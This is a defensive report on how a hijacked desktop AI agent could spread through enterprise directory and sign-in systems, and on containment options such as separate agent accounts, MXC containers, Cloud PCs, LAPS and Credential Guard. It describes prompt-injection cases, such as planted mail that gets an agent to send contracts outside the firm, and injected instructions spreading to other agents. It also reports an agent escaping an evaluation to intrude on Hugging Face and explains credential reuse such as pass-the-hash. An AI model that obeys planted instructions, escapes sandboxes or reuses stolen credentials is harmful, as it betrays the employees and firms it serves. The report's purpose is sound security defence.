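# How a hijacked desktop agent could spread through enterprise identity and directory systems, and what contains it

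## Desktop agents, sign-in systems and the ways an agent is hijacked

A desktop agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by using its files, applications, browser or command line. Companies give these agents to their employees, and an agent normally has some or all of the employee's access, such as the ability to open their mail and change their files. An outsider who gains control of the agent gains that access too. How far the intrusion then spreads depends mostly on the directories and sign-in services that let one account reach hundreds of systems, which are much older than AI agents. Lateral movement is an intruder's progress from one machine or account to others, and containment means keeping the intruder from reaching accounts or systems beyond those first taken.

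### What a desktop agent does

A chatbot produces text for a person to use as they choose, while a desktop agent can act on the computer itself. *Conartist* (2026), a paper about testing such agents for weaknesses, describes a cycle in which the agent observes the computer, a language model reasons about the next step, and the agent takes that step with a tool and observes the result. The cycle can run across web pages, windows, folders and terminals with little human involvement. Along the way, the agent reads a lot of text that strangers wrote, which causes most of the difficulty.

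Claude Cowork, an agent for office work from the AI company Anthropic, is a fairly typical example. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the agent first looks for a connector, a ready-made link to a service such as Gmail, Microsoft 365 or Slack. If there isn't one, it tries a browser. Failing that, it works the screen directly, taking screenshots and clicking and typing as the employee would. It uses the applications on the screen without a sandbox (a sealed-off area that would confine its actions). The software asks permission for each application and blocks some by default, but clicking a link in a permitted mail program can still open a browser the employee never permitted.

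Anthropic does not currently offer screen control on its Team and Enterprise plans. Its absence protects a company less than it might seem to, because connectors already reach the company's mail and documents.

Isolating the agent's code also gives limited protection. Cowork tasks run in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers. That environment cannot reach the customer's network, and it can reach the laptop only through a desktop app and only in folders the employee has connected. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, isolation restricts where code runs but not what the agent can read and do through its access. The same guidance divides an agent's tools into read tools, which fetch an inbox or a screenshot, and write tools, which delete a file, run a command or create a calendar invitation. The damage from a mishap depends almost entirely on which of these tools the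 agent has and what they can reach.

Other companies sell similar products. In June, the software-hosting company GitHub (2026) released a desktop app for its Copilot agent on Windows, macOS and Linux. Programmers can use it to run several agent sessions at once across different projects. A company can give an agent its own directory account, but it is simplest to let the agent use the employee's account.

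### How one sign-in reaches many systems

A directory is the central record of an organisation's users, machines, groups and permissions. When somebody joins the company, an administrator creates one entry and adds it to a few groups. File servers, printers and applications then check the directory instead of keeping their own lists. Microsoft's Active Directory stores this record on servers called domain controllers, which together govern a set of users and machines called a domain. Each domain controller holds a complete copy of its domain's information and passes every change to the others, as Microsoft's *Active Directory Domain Services Overview* explains. An intruder who controls one domain controller therefore has the domain's whole record.

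The examples below are mainly Microsoft products because most public reports concern them. In joint guidance from September 2024, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain describe Active Directory as the world's most widely used system of its kind.

Windows networks use a protocol called Kerberos to let an employee reach many systems after typing a password once. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed Kerberos in the 1980s, and Windows has used it by default since Windows 2000. The laptop turns the password into a key and uses that key to prove to the domain controller that the user knows the password, without sending the password itself. The domain controller returns a ticket-granting ticket, an encrypted and time-limited proof of the sign-in. When the employee opens a shared folder, the laptop presents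 this ticket to the domain controller and receives a service ticket for one file server. The file server checks the service ticket with its own key and then determines what the employee may open.

By design, the employee sees none of this. The ticket-granting ticket can be reused until it expires, as Microsoft's *Key Distribution Center* notes, so a single sign-in can produce service tickets all day. Microsoft's Kerberos overview also describes a delegation feature that lets a service use its client's identity when it connects to services on other machines, so software acting in a person's name is not new here.

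Cloud applications need a similar arrangement, which an identity provider such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta supplies. Microsoft's *Describe the role of the identity provider* explains that the provider verifies the user or program signing in and issues a security token as proof of identity. The application accepts the token because it trusts the provider.

OAuth, a widely used standard, extends this to programs that act for people. An employee agrees to let an application read a calendar, for example, and the application receives a delegated token that allows this without learning the employee's password. It usually receives both a short-lived access token, which opens the service, and a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. The identity provider grants the renewal only if the user is still authorised, according to Microsoft's description of security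 tokens, so an administrator can block renewals centrally. An access token that has already been issued may keep working until it expires.

Tickets and tokens therefore stand in for passwords and can be just as useful to an intruder. An ordinary OAuth access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. A machine stores password derivatives, tickets, keys and tokens, together called cached credentials, so that its user doesn't have to sign in again.

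The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an intruder who controls the directory gains privileged access to every system and user it manages. That access can often extend to cloud services through Entra ID. Removing a determined intruder may require resetting every user's password or rebuilding the directory. The agencies also note that every user in Active Directory has enough permission to look for weaknesses in it and exploit them. This matters for desktop agents because even a junior employee's account gives an intruder a way to start attacking the directory.

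### An invented firm

Pellworth is an invented food wholesaler that serves as an example in the later discussion. It has 400 laptops, each with a desktop agent that works under its employee's account. One help-desk administrator group can reset passwords and sign in to any of the laptops to fix them. One backup service account (an account used by software rather than a person) can read every server so that the nightly copy is complete. The firm has one Active Directory, linked to a cloud identity provider, so that employees sign in once for both the file servers and the web applications. This setup is neither unusual nor careless, and most of it saves somebody work.

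An attacker who hijacks one Pellworth agent could take over many accounts through four pathways. The laptop keeps cached credentials, which may include an administrator's after a help-desk visit. Delegated tokens let the agent act for its employee in cloud mail and files, and whoever controls the agent can use them to reach the employee's colleagues. Service accounts, such as the backup account, often hold wide permissions, and anyone who obtains the password gets all of them. Directory misconfigurations, such as a forgotten permission that lets an ordinary account alter a powerful one, can combine into an attack path, which is a chain of permissions and sign-ins leading from an ordinary account to the most powerful ones.

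### An agent misled by what it reads

Reports of "hijacked" or "malicious" agents often fail to distinguish three situations that call for different remedies. In the first, the agent works normally but obeys text that an outsider has placed where the agent would read it. In the second, an outsider has taken over the agent's software, one of its connectors or the machine it runs on. In the third, the agent belongs to the attacker from the start and is used to break into somebody else's network.

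In prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the misled agent obeys it as if it were an instruction. For example, a recruiter asks a language model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, a technical director there.

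The article's title refers to an older problem in which a web form passes an attacker's text to a database and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by passing the text in a form that the database never treats as a command. David C argues that language models allow no such cure, because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next from all of it. Training a model to give priority to its proper instructions, or marking off the untrusted parts, makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't create a firm boundary. The argument is based on how models work, and David C writes only that complete mitigation may never come. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse injected instructions and scans untrusted content before the model sees it, but still tells customers that the chance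 of an attack is "non-zero", which is consistent with the argument.

An agent can be hijacked even if the employee does nothing wrong. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source the agent consults during the task. The agent can use information from the source but should not take instructions from it, and the attack succeeds when the agent fails to make that distinction. If the source is a file, the attacker does not have to be active when the agent opens it.

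*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a study of agents like the self-hosted assistant OpenClaw, includes 100 test tasks of this kind, all with an honest user and an unaltered request. In one, a document contains a hidden line that reverses a decision, and a misled agent includes the reversed decision in its summary without indicating its source. In another, the agent undoes a software update although the system is healthy. An employee who reads only the agent's report would have no reason to object to either action.

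Attackers can also spread the manipulation over several stages of a task, as *Conartist* describes, instead of putting it all in a single passage. This makes the manipulative text harder to spot by reading.

Criminals have begun to try this outside the laboratory. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, reports live malware on a customer's machine that planted instructions for the machine's coding agent to find. Forever Security sells protection against such attacks and so benefits from reporting them, but malware found on a customer's machine is still stronger evidence than another demonstration.

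### Misuse without theft

Suppose a purchasing clerk at Pellworth asks the agent to go through the week's supplier mail and update the order sheet. One message contains instructions for the agent to send recent contracts to an outside address, and the agent obeys. It already has the clerk's mailbox and folders open for the task. The mail service accepts a token that the identity provider properly issued that morning, and nobody has learned the clerk's password or copied a ticket.

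Most sign-in defences would do little against this attack, because the clerk really had signed in. A stronger password or a second check by phone would have changed nothing. Conditional access is the set of rules an identity provider uses to allow or refuse a sign-in according to user, device, place and risk. The sign-in would have satisfied those rules, because the right clerk was on the right laptop in the right office. The audit log would show the clerk's account sending mail, which is normal for a purchasing clerk.

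In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that designers should assume a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to every tool the agent can call. Designers should therefore set limits with ordinary software rules that do not depend on the model's judgement. The article also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model that processes some party's text should hold only that party's privileges. Taken literally, the rule would stop an office agent from doing much of what companies buy it for, since an agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what a stranger may do. It is still useful for noticing how far most agents' privileges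 exceed that limit.

Anthropic likewise says that an injection can succeed only if the agent reads material from sources the user doesn't trust and can also take actions that would harm the user, so removing either condition makes the attack much harder. Human supervision is less dependable than removing one of these conditions. In modes that skip step-by-step approval, the agent may act on planted text before the employee notices, and scheduled tasks can run while the laptop is off and nobody is watching.

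A misled agent can also spread the injected instructions to other agents. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which treats such instructions as a kind of malware, says that ordinary malware spreads by exploiting networks, stealing credentials or abusing trust between systems, while injected instructions can travel over the connections that AI applications already have. An assistant that reads and writes email can send them to colleagues' assistants, so that one planted text affects many people. At Pellworth, a message from the clerk's real address could reach a few hundred other agents.

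Even if an outsider completely misleads the clerk's agent, it can do only what its tools and the clerk's permissions allow. A purchasing clerk cannot reset the finance director's password, so neither can the agent. To get more access than the clerk has, the attacker needs an administrator's credential left on the laptop, a token with needlessly wide permissions, or a mistake in the directory.

### An agent taken over, and an agent in the attacker's hands

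An outsider who controls the agent's software or machine does not need to persuade the model of anything, so the model's ability to recognise a suspicious sentence may not matter. Add-ons are one way to gain that control. Anthropic warns that the local connectors bundled with plugins and desktop extensions run with the same permissions as any other program the employee runs. A malicious connector can therefore read whatever the employee can read, including credentials cached in files, even if the agent never uses it.

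A less obvious route is through a flaw disclosed in November 2026 in Claude Dispatch, a feature that let users send work from a phone or browser to the Claude agent on a desktop computer. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman found that a browser extension able to control the Claude website could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, or on another computer that used the same Claude account. An employee who signed in to a personal account on a work laptop could therefore expose the laptop to an extension in a browser at home. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman, who works for Forever Security, argues that the underlying design survives in other features that let a web page direct an agent on a machine. Even if that is wrong, Pellworth would have to count its employees' home browsers as a way to reach its 400 laptops.

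An agent that an attacker runs is not a hijacked agent under the definition used here. Hyrax's *Ransomware Affiliate Used Claude Code to Plan Intrusions Across Six Orgs* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security firm Gambit into a suspected member of a ransomware group who used Anthropic's coding agent during intrusions into at least six organisations. Nobody had compromised the agent; it did what its user asked. Security teams now run agents in the same way, with permission. SecuritySenses' *We Gave OpenClaw Red Team Tools (It Found Domain Admin)* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Sophos ran OpenClaw against one of its own older Active Directory networks. The agent produced 23 findings along 11 attack paths in three hours, work that takes the human team three days.

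Victims of such an intrusion may not use desktop agents at all, and restricting employees' agents would not have protected them. These cases show how quickly a capable agent can find a directory's weak points once it is inside, which is also relevant when the agent is a hijacked one. The July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face does not fit neatly into any of the three descriptions, because the agent responsible had reportedly escaped from an internal OpenAI evaluation (Bazalgette, 2026, *When AI Agents Go Off Script*).

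### The public record on directory takeover

News and web searches in early December 2026 found no public case in which a hijacked desktop agent led to control of a whole directory. The searches did not cover the annual reports of incident-response firms, which often describe intrusions without naming the victim and could include such a case.

The nearest published result is a laboratory test from July 2026. Mittelman, Soprin and colleagues (2026), writing for the network-security company Cato Networks, gave a leading AI model an agent platform, tools and background information about its task, and let it work with considerable autonomy against a purpose-built Active Directory network. The agent went from outside access to domain administrator, which controls every user and machine in the domain. But the researchers ran the agent as an attacher would, rather than hijacking an employee's assistant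 with a planted message.

Attackers have tried to hijack agents on working machines, and intruders have long been able to use an ordinary account to gain control of a directory. No public report yet describes an attack that combines the two. That is only weak evidence that none has happened, because companies seldom publish the details of their worst intrusions. Such an attack could also be misidentified, since when an agent works under an employee's account, the directory records its actions as the employee's. An investigator at Pellworth who traced an intrusion to the purchasing clerk's account might reasonably conclude that the clerk had fallen for a phishing email, and close the case.

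## Choosing the account and workspace an agent runs in

Pellworth's investigator could blame the clerk because the clerk and the clerk's agent share an account. A company can separate the two by giving the agent its own account on the laptop, confining it to a container or virtual machine, or running it on a remote computer. Each arrangement changes what an outsider gains by hijacking the agent, but also makes the agent somewhat less useful than one that works in the employee's own session. Whether separation is worth that loss depends partly on how often hijacking succeeds.

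### How often prompt injection succeeds

Anthropic measures how often its models obey planted instructions. *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide for companies from the security vendor Harmonic Security, gives the figures current in mid-September. Without added safeguards, 3.8% of attacks by red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 17.6% against the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic also ran the test with probes that look for planted instructions and a classifier that checks the agent's actions. With both safeguards running, it reports success rates of 0% for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, and 0.3% for Fable 5. Anthropic cautions against comparing these rates with its 2025 figures, so the roughly 1% that the guide used to quote can't serve as a baseline.

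The safeguards clearly help, but it is hard to know how reliable the zeros are because Harmonic Security's summary leaves out the number of attempts. By a standard statistical rule, if *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 3% for 100 attempts and 0.3% for 1,000, the latter being the same as Fable 5's measured rate.

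Even a 0.3% success rate is high for a company with many agents. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose a planted message reaches all 400 agents at Pellworth. At 0.3%, the chance that at least one agent obeys is 1 − 0.997^400, or about 70%. At 3.8%, the rate for Opus 5 without the safeguards, at least one agent would almost certainly obey, and the expected number is about 15.

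The independence assumption is doubtful because Pellworth's agents probably all run the same model, so a message that hijacks one is likely to hijack others. If they all responded identically, the chance of any hijacking would be only 0.3%, but a successful message would hijack all 400 agents. The expected number of hijacked agents is 1.2 either way. Attackers can also rewrite and resend a failed message, which raises their chances over time. But skilled people wrote the attacks in the test, and an ordinary criminal's first try would probably do worse.

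So a company with hundreds of agents should plan for an occasional successful attack. The rates also cover only agents misled by what they read, and don't include attacks by an outsider who gets in through a malicious connector.

### The employee's own session

A Windows session holds one user's desktop, open programs and sign-in. Windows treats an agent in an employee's session as one of the employee's programs, so the agent can open whatever the employee can. *MXC agent containment* (2026), a blog post by an engineer who works on confining OpenClaw, lists SSH keys (used to log in to remote servers), browser cookies and tax returns among the things such an agent can reach. A hijacked agent in the Pellworth clerk's session could also open the clerk's file shares and search the directory. In a help-desk administrator's session it could reset passwords, which is a good reason to keep agents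 out of those sessions even if the firm allows them in other employees' sessions.

The employee gives up nothing under this arrangement, since every file, program and sign-in is already there. There is also no isolation to assess.

In Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, a coding agent such as GitHub Copilot still runs in the user's session, though developers can put its tool calls and the code it generates into containers. Windows can also tag the agent's processes and tokens so that administrators can tell its activity from the employee's. Such a tag might have kept Pellworth's investigator from closing the case, but it would not have reduced what the agent could open.

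### A separate account on the same laptop

In October 2025 Microsoft announced the agent workspace, which gives an agent a standard account (one without administrator rights) and a separate Windows session with its own desktop. The first agent to use it was Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls in applications. These applications run under the agent's account instead of the employee's, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). An administrator can grant or revoke that account's access to files, as with another user's account on the same computer.

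The feature is off by default. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) sets out how it works:

- Only an administrator of the device can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the device.
- Agents can ask for six folders in the employee's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Permission covers both reading and writing.
- In the first preview, turning the feature on was enough to open all six. Since December 2025, preview builds ask the employee for consent by default. The employee can set each agent to "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow".
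- The agent can still use any application installed for all users, and any folder that every signed-in user can open, such as the public user profiles.

A purchasing clerk keeps contracts and price lists in the six folders, so an agent misled by one file in Downloads could still alter or copy everything in Documents. The consent setting doesn't help much once the clerk has chosen "allow always", as people tend to do when they see the same prompt several times a day.

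The workspace protects more against lateral movement. Browsers and many other programs keep their cookies and tokens in parts of the employee's profile outside the six folders. A purely local account also has no directory entry, so signing in to it produces no Kerberos ticket, and a hijacked agent could not search Active Directory for weaknesses as an ordinary user can. That advantage disappears if the employee signs in to company services inside the agent's session or keeps a list of passwords in Documents. It also changes if the company gives the agent its own directory identity, which brings separate risks.

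The main drawback for the employee is that the agent doesn't start with their open programs and signed-in browser, but the two can work at the same time without competing for the mouse. Microsoft also lists some smaller problems from the preview. The computer would not sleep during an active conversation with the agent, and at shutdown it warned that somebody else was still using it.

Microsoft says the workspace rests on "recognized security boundaries" that it will defend under its usual servicing criteria, which means it would treat a way through the boundary as a flaw to fix. That commitment is meaningful, and Windows has separated user accounts for decades, but a commitment to fix flaws does not show how well the boundary holds up when tested.

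Companies probably can't rely on the workspace yet. Microsoft released it in November 2025 to Windows Insiders, who test unfinished versions of Windows. Microsoft's page about it, last revised that December, describes it as an experimental preview, with stricter rules for agent accounts still to come. Its status could have changed since then, but the new controls for agents on company laptops that Microsoft presented at its Ignite conference in November 2026 concerned a different technology.

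### Containers and virtual machines on the laptop

That technology is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations that software may use, and the container enforces the list while the software runs. The agent does not control the list, so it cannot give itself more access. Microsoft wrote in its October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, that "An agent cannot be its own security authority." In the announcement's example, a coding agent updating a website may change the site's files and read the production server's configuration, but the container blocks the agent if it tries to edit that configuration as a shortcut.

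MXC covers several kinds of isolation that differ a good deal in strength. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes the main ones:

- Process isolation runs code inside the employee's own environment but restricts its files and network destinations. It is fast and suits coding agents.
- Session isolation uses a separate account and session, much like the agent workspace, and keeps the agent away from the employee's clipboard, screen and keyboard. Microsoft planned to begin with sessions that have no interactive desktop, which would not suit an agent that works by clicking.
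- A micro-VM is a small virtual machine that the processor's own hardware helps to separate from the rest of the laptop. It is meant for sensitive data and untrusted code.

Microsoft justifies the last of these by citing research that shows language models are developing the ability to escape from sandboxes. This has reportedly happened already, when the agent behind the Hugging Face intrusion escaped from an evaluation. Linux containers, another option on Windows, became generally available in September, and administrators can disable them or restrict where their software comes from (Pogorelec, 2026, *WSL containers are generally available on Windows*).

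A hijacked agent in a container can reach whatever the list allows. If the Pellworth clerk's list includes the contracts folder and the mail service, a hijacked agent can still mail the contracts to a stranger. But it can't read the browser's cookies or open a file server that isn't on the list. If the list is short, that would stop many attempts to move from the clerk's laptop to other accounts.

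A container's protection also depends on how much of the agent runs inside it. Developers can put the whole agent in a container, only its plugins, or only the code the model writes. If only the generated code is inside, an injected instruction can still take effect through the agent's connectors. A malicious connector left outside would keep all the employee's permissions.

The inconvenience is mostly in listing what the agent needs, since it will fail unexpectedly when it needs something that nobody thought to include. Windows now has a learning and permissive mode that lets administrators watch what an agent uses before they enforce anything. Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, thinks this mode deserves more attention than it gets, since nobody wants to discover on the first day that a tool depended on something the company has just blocked. However, watching an agent does not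 contain it. The developers' version of MXC has a similar audit mode that switches the sandbox off for the run, and its instructions warn against using that mode on untrusted code.

There is little evidence that these containers would hold against a capable attacker. In June, Microsoft warned on its project page that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that some of the generated policies allowed too much. Origin's close reading of the code that month documented how the isolation works but expressly did not assess whether it holds. Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the first stable release.

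*Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal technical notes that follows the project through that release, records that the virtual-machine options remained experimental. Removing the warning changed none of the underlying sandboxes, though Microsoft had fixed some of the early gaps by then. The notes recommend treating MXC, at least for now, as a guardrail against accidents and not as a boundary against a determined attacker. They also report that programmers on the forum Hacker News doubted the code's quality. One commenter there claimed to have escaped from the sandbox but posted no evidence when asked. None of this shows that the containers fail, but a company that adopts them today is mainly trusting Microsoft's engineering, which may turn out to be good.

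MXC's containers have been generally available since October, but central control through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, was still incomplete after Ignite. In October, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Intune policies for the containers would come "soon". On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was rolling out policies that limit a container's file and network access, but only for supported agents. Burgerhout, reading Microsoft's list of Ignite announcements, found that the process-container controls were still in preview and only the learning and permissive mode was generally available. Pellworth could therefore choose agents that use MXC now, but setting the limits for all 400 laptops from one place would mean relying on unfinished software.

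### A machine hosted elsewhere

An agent can run in the cloud instead of on the employee's laptop. Windows 365 for Agents, generally available since June at the latest, gives each agent a Cloud PC, a Windows computer that Microsoft hosts and the customer manages through Intune. An agent hijacked there has no access to the employee's laptop or the credentials stored on it. Microsoft says any damage stays within "a disposable cloud instance".

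That is true of the machine but not necessarily of the accounts. An agent that signs in to the company's mail from a Cloud PC can misuse it as easily as one on a laptop, and deleting the Cloud PC will not bring the contracts back. According to Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents documentation*, these computers come with a managed identity, so that identity's permissions largely determine what a hijacked agent could reach. If the company also connects the Cloud PC to its internal network, an intruder there has some of the same opportunities as on a laptop. The employee also has to put files where the agent can find them, and the company has to pay for another computer.

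Claude Cowork made a similar move. Its sandbox used to run on the employee's computer. Since July 2026 it has run on Anthropic's servers by default, according to Harmonic Security, although existing desktop installations can still run it locally. Cloud sessions are on by default for Team customers but off for Enterprise customers.

A cloud session has no access to the customer's network, so code running there has no direct route to Pellworth's domain controllers. The session's internet traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which the sandbox cannot reconfigure. Connector tokens also stay outside the sandbox, because Anthropic's servers make the connector calls. Keeping the tokens there probably helps containment most. A misled agent could misuse the clerk's mailbox during the session, but code in the sandbox could not copy the mailbox token for an attacker to use later.

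Anthropic notes that a customer's restrictions on outgoing traffic do not apply to Claude's web search, web fetching or connectors, which are the channels an injected instruction would most likely use. According to Harmonic Security, the session can open only connected folders on the laptop and cannot access SSH keys or stored credentials for Amazon's and Google's cloud services. However, the contents of any file Claude opens go to Anthropic's servers, which some companies will not accept.

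When Cowork runs locally, its code runs in a dedicated Linux virtual machine on the laptop, where the company's device policies still apply. Those policies don't cover cloud sessions. But the laptop is inside the company's network. Harmonic Security leaves the choice to each customer, which seems right. For a firm worried mainly about its directory, the cloud session looks better because it runs outside the internal network, and a misconfigured laptop can't easily change that. The evidence for either option comes mostly from Anthropic's descriptions, and Harmonic Security sells services to companies that use Cowork.

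### Why computer use escapes Cowork's checks

Cowork's isolation does not cover computer use, Anthropic's term for Claude controlling the employee's screen. When Claude opens a file or runs code, the request goes through a permission check or to the isolated environment. Anthropic warns that clicks and keystrokes on the screen bypass these safeguards.

The likely reason is that a click contains little information for software to check. If Claude asks for a file by name, the desktop app can compare the file's location with the list of connected folders and refuse the request if the file is outside them. A click specifies only a position on the screen. The spreadsheet or mail program under the pointer determines what happens next, and it runs with the employee's permissions because the employee opened it.

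Several protections therefore don't apply to computer use. Claude can open, change or delete files outside the connected folders through any application the employee has approved. Cowork normally asks before it permanently deletes a file, but Anthropic notes that this protection does not cover computer use. An employee who approves a file manager has in effect approved every folder it can open, including shared folders on the company's servers. The remaining protections are approval for each application, a list of blocked applications that the employee maintains, and the Escape key, which somebody watching can press to stop the agent at once. A company that needs an agent to operate a screen would do better to run it on a separate hosted machine that is signed in to few accounts.

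The company plans lack computer use, but an employee may have a personal subscription that includes it. Harmonic Security explains that a company on an Enterprise plan can have its network block personal Claude accounts, although the documented coverage does not mention mobile apps or the Chrome extension. Companies on Team plans cannot enforce this block. If Pellworth were on a Team plan, a clerk could sign in to a personal account on the work laptop and let that account's agent use the screen, and none of the firm's Cowork settings would apply. The firm's remaining option would be to block Claude's website for everyone.

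## Limiting the credentials stored on the agent's machine

Many companies will run agents on employees' laptops despite the weaker isolation, because the files and programs are already there. They can still limit which credentials an intruder finds on a hijacked laptop. The purchasing clerk's laptop at Pellworth may hold credentials for the clerk, a visiting help-desk administrator, background software, and a local administrator account that also exists on all the other laptops.

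### What a work computer keeps, and why

Windows and the programs that run on it store several kinds of credential to spare the user repeated sign-ins.

| Stored on the laptop | Why it is there | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Password hash | Answers servers without asking for the password again | Until the password changes |
| Kerberos tickets | Open file shares and other internal services | Until they expire |
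| Passwords for services and scheduled tasks | Let software start with nobody present | Until somebody changes them |
| Primary refresh token | Signs the user in to cloud applications | 14 days, renewed while the laptop is in use |
| Browser session cookies | Keep websites signed in | Each website decides, often a long time |
| Developers' keys in files | Let scripts run unattended | Until somebody revokes them |

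A hash is a fixed-length value computed from a password that cannot be directly reversed to recover the password. Windows holds hashes and tickets in memory for every account with an open session, according to Microsoft's *Cached and Stored Credentials Technical Overview*. That includes administrators who have connected from another machine and accounts that run services. Windows also keeps a hash on disk for each account that exists only on that machine, such as the built-in administrator.

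The primary refresh token does for cloud applications roughly what the ticket-granting ticket does for file servers. Windows uses it to obtain tokens for individual applications without prompting the user, as Microsoft's *What is a Primary Refresh Token?* explains.

The term "cached credentials" causes some confusion because many administrators use it for the records that let an employee sign in when the laptop can't reach a domain controller. The laptop uses those records only to check a password locally, and an intruder can't present them to another computer, so they matter much less than the items in the table.

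Developers often leave keys in ordinary files for convenience. Microsoft's *Credential Theft and How to Secure Credentials* describes IT teams that forget to delete setup files containing an administrator's password in readable or easily decoded form. The remedy is to delete those setup files, change the passwords, and move developers' keys into a managed store. The Windows protections described below mostly don't cover secrets in ordinary files.

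### Why a hash can stand in for a password

NTLM, an older Windows sign-in protocol, is the clearest example of how a stored derivative can replace a password. When a laptop asks a server for access, the server sends a random challenge. The laptop combines the challenge with the user's password hash and returns the result. The server, or a domain controller on its behalf, repeats the calculation and compares the results. Neither calculation uses the password itself, so anyone who holds the hash can answer correctly.

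Security specialists have called this "pass the hash" since the 1990s. A longer password doesn't stop an intruder who already has the hash, because the intruder doesn't need to guess the password. Changing the password helps because it changes the hash. Windows computes the hash without a salt (a random value that would make each result different), so two accounts with the same password have the same hash.

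Microsoft is gradually removing NTLM. *Advancing Windows security* (Gewida, 2026) describes a plan to disable network NTLM by default in the next major Windows Server release and the related desktop releases. Administrators will still be able to turn it back on, and companies with old applications probably will. Even with NTLM gone, an intruder can still copy and reuse Kerberos tickets.

### Taking away local administrator rights

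An ordinary program in the clerk's session cannot read the memory where Windows keeps other people's credentials, but one with administrator rights can usually gain access to it. Windows encrypts some of what it stores, though Microsoft acknowledges that someone with system-level access can still extract credentials the way Windows itself does.

If the clerk has no administrator rights, neither does an agent in the clerk's session. This protects other people's credentials on the laptop. It does little for the clerk's own, because any program running as the clerk can read the clerk's files and the passwords saved in Windows' Credential Manager. An intruder may find an unpatched flaw that grants administrator rights anyway.

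This defence also stops employees from installing much of their own software, so they have to ask the help desk. An administrator may sign in to the laptop to handle each request, which may leave behind a credential more valuable than any the clerk has. The defence therefore works best if the firm also changes how its help desk signs in.

### A different administrator password on each laptop

Companies usually set up laptops by copying one disk image, which often gives every laptop the same local administrator account. If Pellworth did this, all 400 laptops would have the same administrator password and therefore the same hash. An intruder who obtained the hash from the clerk's laptop could use it to try to take over the other 399, each with its own stored credentials. To shut the intruder out, the firm would have to change the password on all 400.

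Giving each of the 400 laptops a unique password is a simple change, and it means the stolen hash opens only the laptop it came from, which the intruder already controls.

With the Local Administrator Password Solution (LAPS), a feature built into Windows, each laptop generates a random password for its local administrator account and stores a copy in Active Directory or Entra ID, where authorised staff can look it up. The laptop replaces the password when it expires, and can also replace it soon after somebody uses it. Microsoft includes LAPS in all supported editions of Windows at no charge, and storing the passwords in Active Directory needs no further licence.

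The remaining weakness is the directory, which now holds all 400 passwords. Anyone who can read them can log in to every laptop. Microsoft's *Key concepts in Windows LAPS* says it is most secure to let only Domain Admins, the group that controls the whole domain, read the passwords. At Pellworth, this would mean using the firm's most powerful accounts every time a laptop needed repair, which doesn't seem worth it. The same guidance allows for giving help-desk staff access to some employees' machines, with tighter limits for executives' laptops. Pellworth could divide its laptops among several help-desk groups so that no single help-desk account could read all 400 passwords.

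LAPS can interrupt the automated installation of new laptops if it changes a password that the installer is still using. It also manages only local accounts, so it does not protect the account of a directory administrator who signs in to a laptop.

### Hardware-isolated storage

Credential Guard protects directory credentials by using the processor's virtualisation features to keep password hashes and ticket-granting tickets in a small, separate process. The rest of Windows sends requests to this process but cannot read its contents. According to Microsoft's *Credential Guard overview*, even malware with administrator rights cannot extract them. That is the vendor's own description, though the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recommends the feature in *Enable Credential Guard*.

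It leaves a fair amount exposed. Microsoft lists these gaps, among others:

- Local accounts, which is one reason to use LAPS as well.
- Kerberos service tickets. An intruder could still copy a ticket for one file server, but not the ticket-granting ticket that produces new ones.
- Passwords that a key logger records as somebody types them, or that a user enters for an NTLM sign-in.
- Credentials that other software manages in its own way.

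Credential Guard has been on by default on eligible machines since Windows 11 version 22H2. It stays off after an upgrade if somebody had explicitly turned it off beforehand, so administrators need to check each laptop. Administrators can turn it off remotely unless they lock the setting in the firmware, and an intruder with enough access might do the same.

The main cost is the licence. Credential Guard requires an Enterprise or Education edition of Windows, so if Pellworth had bought its laptops with Windows Pro, it would have to pay for an upgrade. Credential Guard also stops some old applications from working, including those that need NTLMv1, an early version of NTLM. However, Microsoft's *Manage NTLMv1 changes and prevent network authentication issues in Windows* (2025) explains that updates from 13 October 2026 block NTLMv1-derived credentials by default on recent versions of Windows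 even where Credential Guard is off. Such applications may therefore stop working even if a firm avoids Credential Guard.

### Tokens that work on only one device

Credential Guard does not protect browser cookies. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) states that malware with access to a machine can read the files and memory where browsers keep cookies, and that software alone cannot reliably prevent this on any operating system. The paper proposes making stolen cookies useless on other machines.

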